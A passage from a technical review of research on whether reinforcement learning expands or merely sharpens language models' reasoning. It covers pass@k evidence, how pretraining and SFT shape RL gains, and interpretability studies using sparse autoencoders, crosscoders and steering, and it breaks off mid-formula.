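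Leaked questions also affect the comparison between the selection and building views. A base model that has memorised a question is more likely to produce its answer at least once in hundreds of attempts, which raises its pass@k. Memorisation may have helped Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 in Yue and colleagues' test. But Kim and colleagues' base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved more than half of the AIME 2025 questions when given many attempts, although even the 7B version could not complete any of those questions from memory. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of base models' success with many attempts.

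Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training with true rewards beat that control by only 7.7 points. Even that difference may not all be new reasoning, because true rewards can also make a model better at recalling answers or following the required format.

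## How earlier training stages decide what reinforcement learning can add

The selection and building views may each be right about a different kind of starting model. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it do so often. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning might let it solve problems that it would not have solved before in any feasible number of attempts. To test this, researchers have to vary the earlier stages of training and keep the reinforcement learning the same. They have mostly used small models, because repeating the pretraining of a model like Qwen3 would cost far too much.

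### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They applied GRPO directly to each checkpoint. For comparison, they also ran SFT on each checkpoint, using one written solution per question, before applying GRPO. The training questions resembled those in GSM8K.

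Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about one nine-thousandth as many as Qwen3 used, direct RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Drawing 32 answers to each question probably helped. If the model solved every training question 2% of the time, 48% of groups of 32 would contain a correct answer, compared with 15% of groups of eight. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL did as well as SFT followed by RL, without using any written solutions.

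Some runs that started from checkpoints trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed when only the random seed changed. The 18% comes from a run that succeeded. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful one, but accuracy hardly improved and pass@32 fell. On held-out questions, the failed run earned only the small reward for correct formatting.

RL applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands a base model's abilities and that sharpening appears only after SFT. They suspect that the model has already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, which leaves little for it to discover during RL.

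This conclusion depends on measuring direct RL against the pretrained checkpoint but RL after SFT against the fine-tuned model, which already had a higher pass@32. From 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended with about the same pass@32, so both were expansion when measured from the pretrained checkpoint. SFT seems to have produced the same gain as direct RL, only earlier, which is a weaker finding than SFT preventing the model from exploring.

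SFT can even produce the larger gain. The dataset has about 23 written solutions per question, and a model trained on all of them had a higher pass@32 than the models from either route that used RL. But SFT also lowered scores on six general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

Direct RL was less successful on the harder MATH problems, where it scored below SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues first tried a larger model as a remedy. A 4B model trained on the same 50 billion tokens scored higher before and after RL, but did not gain more from it. They also trained a 1B model on another 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text, and it gained much more from RL than the 4B model or the original model. More than 1.1 billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the new text also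 made the training data more like the test. The result agrees with OctoThinker, in which mathematical mid-training made Llama respond better to the same recipe.

### Why zero RL narrowed other models

Yue and colleagues found sharpening in zero RL, which has no SFT stage, so SFT can't have caused it there. Part of the disagreement may come from how many attempts each study gave its models. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, but the base models in Yue's study often caught up only after tens or hundreds. A model that is ahead at 32 attempts could therefore lose its lead by 256.

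Training settings explain little of the difference between the two studies' results. Bansal and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but when Yue and colleagues added the same penalty to one of their runs, pass@128 fell sharply while pass@1 stayed about the same. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k increased. The prompts are also an unlikely cause. Bansal and colleagues gave the pretrained checkpoints eight worked examples, the number that suited them best, and gave the trained models none. This favours the checkpoints, so it makes the gain from RL look smaller.

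The starting models differed far more. Qwen2.5-7B already solved most of GSM8K before reinforcement learning, so there were few new problems it could learn to solve and many it could stop solving. It had probably also seen solutions to many common test questions in pretraining, which could have had the same effect as SFT on those questions. But Llama-3.1-8B also lost its lead over many attempts, and it showed little sign of having memorised the solutions, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

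Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) found both effects in a single trained model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. The recipe and the base model were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the tasks.

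Cheng and colleagues point out that pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on problems with a success rate near $1/k$. With 1,024 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has about a 10% chance of solving a problem. If training raises the rate to once in 500, the chance rises to 87%, but ordinary accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. Raising a success rate from 20% to 90% adds 70 points to pass@1 but has no visible effect on pass@1024. A training run can therefore appear to expand a model's abilities on one benchmark and sharpen them on another just by changing how often the model uses methods it already has.

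To look for changes in how the model solves problems, one study compared the methods in 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the trained one. A language model grouped the answers by method, separating exhaustive search from algebra, for example. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained one. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's answers to the same question. Because the sample included only 16 base answers per question, many of these methods may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

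The effect also depends on the training questions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics set made pass@1024 move in the opposite direction on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

Reinforcement learning can also expand a model's abilities after SFT. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27B model that writes formal specifications for programs. After SFT, the model solved 85.7% of the problems within 256 attempts, and adding RL raised this to 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. This difference is much larger than chance would produce, so RL after SFT does not always just sharpen existing abilities.

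SFT may still narrow a model in some settings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models that answer questions over several steps. With 64 attempts on one category of question, the RL model did best and the SFT model did worse than the base model. On another category, RL did not change what the model could solve. SFT before RL is evidently one of several influences on what RL can add, and the model's initial success rate on the task seems to matter more.

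### Training on problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the initial success rate directly. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on each other, then writes it up as a story, for example about animals in a zoo. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step is correct, which largely removes lucky guesses.

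In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of the same length, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever questions they used for RL. The base model could still solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 problems raised pass@128 on both these and the longer ones. They call the 11-to-14 range the edge of competence, where problems are too hard for the model to solve reliably but easy enough for it to earn some rewards.

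This is the clearest evidence that the two views describe different starting points, since the same base model shows both effects. It also weakens the case against SFT. The base model was pretrained on worked solutions in the same format as its later answers, which is close to SFT, and RL still expanded what it could solve.

A second experiment varied the mix of stories in the pretraining problems. Nearly all the problems used one kind of story, and a small share used a second kind, always with only two operations. RL then trained the model on both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model's skills did not transfer to it during RL. At 1%, they did, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include the basic steps in the new setting, but not long solutions.

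Zhang and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. Mid-training continued next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and RL used the same range. To compare costs, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{RL} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $r = 6$ the answers per question and $L = 2{,}048$ the length allowed for each. One RL question therefore costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

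Allocating 20% of the training budget to RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, allocating 80% to RL gave the best pass@1 and pass@128. Combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. Mid-training apparently made the basic solutions reliable enough for RL to extend them. The best split may be quite different for larger models and natural text, where mid-training data rarely match the later RL problems so exactly.

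### What pretraining loss predicts

Chess allows similar control with a much larger choice of training data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied GRPO to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

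For each run, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the computation $C$ spent on RL:

$$R(C) = R_{ref} + B\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{ref}}.$$

$R_{ref}$ is the accuracy at a chosen amount of computation, $C_{ref}$, and $B$ is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in computation. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher $R_{ref}$, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value that was strongest at the largest amount of RL. More pretraining tokens also went with a larger $B$, with a correlation of 0.84. The line can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The values at the largest amount of RL probably include some extrapolation.

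Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1B language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that a checkpoint's pass@k before RL broadly predicts its pass@k afterwards.

In chess, unlike pass@1, pass@16 stayed nearly flat after RL for all but the smallest models, and using the same computation for more pretraining often raised it more. To see why, the researchers compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had high probability in the SFT model. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that already had high probability. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others can leave overall pass@16 almost unchanged.

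The rare correct moves are consistent with either view, since the SFT model already gave them some probability. All the RL in this study followed SFT, so the results don't show whether RL without SFT first would have raised pass@16.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

A model that gives different answers on different attempts can score higher on pass@k at large $k$. Karouzos and colleagues measured this variety in 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, used another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of vectors. Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives direct answers, goes through the same three kinds of training stage as Olmo 3 Think but with different data. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

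| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's answers lost most of their variety during SFT on traces from its two teachers. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, used data from more sources, and recovered part of the lost variety. SFT can therefore reduce or increase variety. RL slightly increased variety in Think, so RL after SFT does not always make answers more uniform.

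A model can give less varied answers without losing ability, because making fewer mistakes also reduces variety. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in variety remained on three mathematics tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so almost all of the drop there came from removing errors.

RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks. These models may have kept their variety because training changed them little on many of the tasks. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K in this test, about as much as the base model. The researchers also removed the reasoning text before measuring variety, so answers reached by different methods could look alike if they had the same conclusion.

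### SFT scores that mislead

If SFT affects how much a model can gain from RL, the model that scores best after SFT may not be the best one to train with RL. To test this, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then applied GRPO and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

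In one set of models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Repeated examples and short examples both made SFT accuracy a less reliable predictor. Eight passes over the same data gave a better SFT score than two, but a worse result after RL. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during SFT and then gained less from RL than models trained on a random selection.

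SFT brought no lasting benefit for Qwen3-4B-Base. More SFT examples greatly raised its score before RL but left its final score about the same, and repeated passes over the same examples lowered the final score. The model may already have learned what those examples cover.

A model with a higher SFT score can gain less from reinforcement learning. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while another always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has higher accuracy, but GRPO gets no learning signal from it because its answers in every group are all right or all wrong. The first model gets both right and wrong answers in about 94% of groups of eight, so it can keep improving. Its pass@64 is almost 100%, compared with 40% for the second.

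Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT was a better guide to accuracy after RL. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models by that accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
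| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out SFT examples worked about as well for choosing the number of examples and passes. This loss rises when a model begins to memorise its training examples, even if test accuracy is still improving. It isn't a fair way to compare different datasets, because each has its own held-out examples.

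*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar case with Qwen3-8B-Base. DFT, a variant of SFT, produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from later RL, especially on pass@16. Accuracy after SFT is still somewhat useful, since all the correlations in the table are well above zero, but it is least useful for choosing between models with similar scores.

### Two measurements and three regimes

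Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes a framework that would explain why the studies disagree. It describes a model's starting point on a task by two measurements, both made before RL. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, measured as pass@k at the largest practical $k$. The second is whether it has the component skills. A tester splits a solution into steps, gives the model everything it needs for one step, and records how often it carries out that step correctly. The weakest step sets the score:

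$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x),$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the success rate on step $j$ of problem $x$. A model that succeeds at three steps 95%, 90% and 20% of the time therefore scores 20%.

When both measurements are high, the framework predicts amplification, meaning that RL should raise pass@1 a good deal and pass@k at large $k$ very little. The problems with 2 to 10 operations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit this description, as do most of the standard mathematics tests that Yue and colleagues used.

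A task is composition-limited when the model has the skills but almost never produces a whole solution. RL can raise pass@k on such a task, even at large $k$, if the model sometimes earns a reward. If it never does, the model needs easier problems or worked examples first. The rewrite-grammar experiment is an example, because its base model knew the single steps but never solved the hardest problems.

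When both measurements are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model needs more pretraining, mid-training or SFT before RL can help. The story type that Zhang and colleagues left out of pretraining is an example. The fourth combination, frequent solutions but missing skills, suggests that the skill test is faulty, or that the model has memorised answers or found a shortcut.

Qu tested the framework on a very simple task. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451. Each problem combined both operations in two to four steps. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B did on 150 new problems after different kinds of supervised training.

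| Supervised training before RL | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

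The model trained separately on F and G performed each operation perfectly but gained nothing from RL, because it never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After training on 100 examples that combined F and G, it occasionally produced one, and RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 such examples, it was already good before RL, and most of the further gain was in pass@1. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also gained nothing from RL after training separately on F and G.

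Gemma-3-1B was an exception. After training on F and G separately, it also solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts, but RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. According to the training logs, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL enough correct answers to learn from. Measuring pass@k on a test set can therefore miss the rare successes that matter during training.

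These results mainly support the first measurement, though part of that support was nearly guaranteed because GRPO cannot improve a model that never succeeds. The skill measurement did less well. The model trained on F and then on 300 combined examples scored 0% on G alone, but it used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring skills as well gives better predictions than measuring complete solutions alone.

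The skills did affect how well the supervised examples worked. After training on the same 100 combined examples, all three models that already knew both operations solved some test problems, while the three that knew only F solved none. Measuring these skills may therefore be more useful for predicting whether a few worked examples will prepare a model for RL than for predicting the effect of RL itself.

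A model's success rate before reinforcement learning doesn't determine how much it will gain. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 20.4% of a set of two-part tasks within 64 attempts after SFT, slightly more than the 18.0% Qu's model solved after 100 combined examples. Qwen3-8B's best GRPO checkpoint reached only 24.4%, a change within the margin of error, while Qu's model rose to 48.2%. The tasks and training settings differed, and the larger model had only one GRPO run.

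Qu's framework also doesn't specify how high each measurement must be to count as high. Skills are even harder to measure in natural mathematics, because a problem can have several solutions with different steps. A stronger test would fix the thresholds in advance, sort such problems into the three regimes before RL, and then check whether forecasts that use the skill scores are more accurate than forecasts from pass@k alone.

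## What each training recipe changes inside the model

Training may give a model new procedures or make it use old ones more often, and comparing answers cannot show which. Some researchers therefore compare the trained model's activations with those of its starting model. At each token, every layer reads a list of numbers called the residual stream (1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B) and adds its output to that list. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

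A sparse autoencoder finds such directions automatically. It learns a dictionary of them and rebuilds each activation $x$ from only a few. In a common version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) and a strength on each token (its value in $z$). Researchers, or a language model working for them, then name the feature after the text on which it is strongest.

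A feature can activate strongly on some text without affecting the model's output. To test a feature's effect, researchers use steering, which means they add its direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and see how the output changes.

### Steering a base model at moments the trained model chooses

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a reasoning model's accuracy a base model can reach with a few steering directions and a signal for when to use them. The study covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, four were DeepSeek's distilled models, and the ninth was QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

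For each trained model, the researchers first averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages to learn a dictionary of 5 to 15 features, with at most three active per sentence. A language model named the categories, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps". When the researchers retrained one of these dictionaries with different random seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs.

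The researchers then looked for a direction in the base model that would produce each category. They ran the base model on the trained model's answers and marked every token the base model would not have chosen. They used the dictionary to assign each marked token to a category. They then trained one direction per category, along with a small network that sets how strongly to apply it, to make the base model more likely to produce the marked tokens.

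In the final test, the base model writes the answer while the trained model reads along. If both would choose the same next token, the base model continues undisturbed. If they differ, the trained model's activations select a category, and the program adds that category's direction to the base model about 37% of the way through its layers. The result is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

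$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}.$$

The last column averages recovery over GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other MATH questions.

| Trained model | Base model | MATH500: base, hybrid, trained | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3%, 36.2%, 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1%, 55.2%, 58.6% | 81% |
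| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9%, 75.7%, 87.6% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1%, 81.8%, 95.8% | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5%, 68.1%, 93.4% | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3%, 33.1%, 94.0% | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4%, 69.5%, 97.0% | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0%, 66.4%, 97.5% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9%, 66.3%, 98.3% | 20% |

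The four models trained only with reinforcement learning average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

The three 32B pairs are the best comparison because they share a base model. On MATH500, steering towards Open-Reasoner-Zero added 20.7 points, while steering towards either of the other two added 5.4, although all three trained models scored between 95.8% and 98.3%. Steering also acted on fewer tokens in the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrid, about 12% compared with 23%. The two 1.5B pairs are harder to compare because only one of their base models specialises in mathematics.

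Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use procedures its base already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The first conclusion agrees with the selection view. QwQ-32B's low recovery suggests that the effects of learning from written traces persist even after later reinforcement learning.

### Whether the timing signal carries the answer

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time for the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. On GSM8K and MATH500, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs. Choosing a random category at each steered token reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Recovery with random directions was −28% for the smaller model and −13% for the larger. When the steered tokens were chosen at random, it was −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger.

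These controls show that the directions, the categories and the choice of tokens all contribute. The trained model may still supply more than timing, because it processes the whole answer and computes its own next token at every step. Suppose the base model is about to write 54 and the trained model would write the correct result, 56. Because they disagree, the program pushes the base model at exactly the token where the error would occur. Even a general push towards "calculation" might then be enough to change the digit.

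Steering a few directions on a small share of tokens could in principle carry enough information to produce correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it cannot. In a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens, the choice of which tokens to steer could alone carry up to about 260 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10. This is an upper limit, and nothing in the training encourages the models to send answers this way. A more realistic concern is that the steering helps the model spot errors.

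Such help probably does not explain the difference between recipes, because the distilled models gave the same kind of signal on more tokens and their hybrids improved much less. Such help could still inflate the 76%, though. A stricter test would choose the moments with a small classifier that uses only the base model's activations.

A better prompt might also have recovered some of the accuracy. The base models received only the question, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% in this test and its hybrid scored 90.7%, but the same base model scored 88.2% in Zeng and colleagues' evaluation. The two evaluations differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

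The low recovery for distilled models may also have other causes. For the 14B distilled model, two categories, restating the problem and metacognitive remarks, accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500. The answers used to train the directions also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which left few examples for training directions for the later stages of a long solution. Venhoff and colleagues accept that a better method of finding directions might recover more.

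### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 50 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 50 in another. This makes it hard to follow a feature through training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved the problem by training one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints together and then freezing it. They define the drift of feature $f$ as the change in its average strength between the start and step $T$:

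$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0).$$

The main experiment followed 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Alibaba had already tuned this model to answer questions, so the experiment is not zero RL. Only about ten of the dictionary's 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output.

Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical typesetting, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, and weakened features that respond to objects and units in the problem or to connecting phrases. The sets of active features before and after training overlapped by 72%, so the change was not negligible. The dictionary may miss some changes because it was trained on activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

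Du and colleagues then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features at layer 27. They measured both strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is in the required wrapper, and format-free accuracy, which counts it anywhere.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-free accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
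| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, mostly by making the model use the wrapper. The study's confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so the steered and trained models' strict scores differ by two answers. The changes in format-free accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the steering strength ruined the output, and strict accuracy fell to zero.

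This run plateaued early because its learning rate was falling. When Du and colleagues restarted training and held the rate constant for 2,000 more steps, format-free accuracy reached 0.408, up from the starting model's 0.300, and 98.3% of answers had the wrapper. If the test again had about 120 problems, that is about 13 more correct answers, which suggests some improvement in reasoning, but the sample is small.

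They also found a group of features that seem to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered format-free accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the starting model, and strengthening them by a fixed amount evidently cannot replace whatever keeps them active.

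Worked examples in the prompt similarly helped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Before reinforcement learning, they raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after training. They raised its MATH-500 score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, well below the 61.4% it reached after training.

### Why the 76% and the 80% measure different things

Du and colleagues state that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they do not show how they calculated that figure. The share calculated from their strict scores is $(19.2-5.0)/(17.5-5.0)$, or about 114%. Even if another test gave 80%, it would not confirm the 76% from Venhoff and colleagues, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

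| | Venhoff and colleagues, 76% | Du and colleagues, "80%" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Four base models, 0.5B to 32B | One 1.5B model already tuned to answer questions |
| Main gain reproduced | Correct answers, whatever the format | Correct answers in the required wrapper |
| Place of steering | About 37% of the way through the layers | Layer 27 of 28 |
| Timing and choice of directions | The trained model selects both during the answer | The same directions throughout the answer |

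The 76% figure refers to problem solving while a trained model processes the same text. The steering by Du and colleagues doesn't require a trained model alongside, but it mainly changes how the steered model presents its answers.

### One feature space for SFT and reinforcement learning

Comparing several models requires a dictionary that they share. A sparse crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all the models but a separate direction in each. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used one for a base model ($O$), its SFT version ($S$) and its RL version ($R$). For a token $x$, with activation $a^{(i)}$ in model $i$,

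$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=O,S,R} W^{(i)}_{enc}a^{(i)}(x)+b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)}(x)=W^{(i)}_{dec}f(x)+b^{(i)}_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most strengths at zero. If only the SFT model uses a feature, the feature's direction is long in that model and close to zero in the others. The attribution score measures this as a share. For feature $k$ and the SFT model it is

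$$\mathrm{MAS}_S=\frac{\|W^{(S)}_{dec,k}\|_1}{\|W^{(O)}_{dec,k}\|_1+\|W^{(S)}_{dec,k}\|_1+\|W^{(R)}_{dec,k}\|_1}.$$

If a feature has lengths of 1, 8 and 1 in the base, SFT and RL models, its SFT score is 0.8. A score of about a third in every model means that the three share the feature equally.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT versions were trained on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement learning versions were trained on their own answers to the same problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. SFT created many features that were largely specific to the SFT model, while reinforcement learning created few. Crosscoders that compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each trained version separately showed the same difference.

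Two choices in the crosscoder analysis may make the changes from reinforcement learning look smaller than they are. The crosscoders cover only the middle layer, while Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the output. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which is probably closer to the SFT models' long solutions than to the RL models' own writing.

Shi and colleagues also report that features from SFT settle early, while those from reinforcement learning keep changing. They base this on a comparison of separately trained crosscoders from five checkpoints, although they warn elsewhere that separate crosscoders may learn different features. Using the fixed dictionary, which avoids this problem, Du and colleagues found that 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps.

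In another experiment, Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the RL models' gains outside mathematics. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, and found 50 features in the 4B model that were stronger in the RL version across five tests. Setting these features to zero made the RL model fail 46% of the selected OpenBookQA questions, and strengthening them in the base model let it solve 36%.

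The selection of questions exaggerates both effects. The RL model starts at 100% on these questions and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. Random guessing among OpenBookQA's four options would score 25%. On PIQA, which has two options, strengthening the features let the 4B base model solve 28% of the selected questions, fewer than random guessing would. Repeating the test with random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the 50 features tested.

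### How far training moves the activations

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall shift in activations without dividing them into features. The study trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 problems in three ways: with GRPO, with SFT on Qwen3-32B answers that included long reasoning, and with SFT on Qwen3-32B answers without it.

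The study used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It took the average position along the top two directions at each layer, averaged these positions over all layers, and measured the distance between the base model and each trained version.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
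| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on direct answers | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

On mathematics, GRPO moved the activations less than half as far as either kind of SFT. On tasks that need little reasoning, it moved them almost as far as SFT on long reasoning did. Averaging over layers before measuring the distance can hide changes, because shifts in opposite directions cancel.

The models' output probabilities showed a similar contrast, changing less after GRPO than after SFT on direct answers. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after GRPO and 0.372 after SFT. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the values were 0.019 and 0.283.

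### New attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied which heads become important during training. They gave a model two versions of a prompt, one ending with the opening words of a typical reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the other with those of its base model's answer. For each connection between parts of the network, they estimated how much the difference between the two versions affects the output. If part $u$ has activations $z_u$ and $z'_u$ in the two versions, the connection from $u$ to $v$ gets the score

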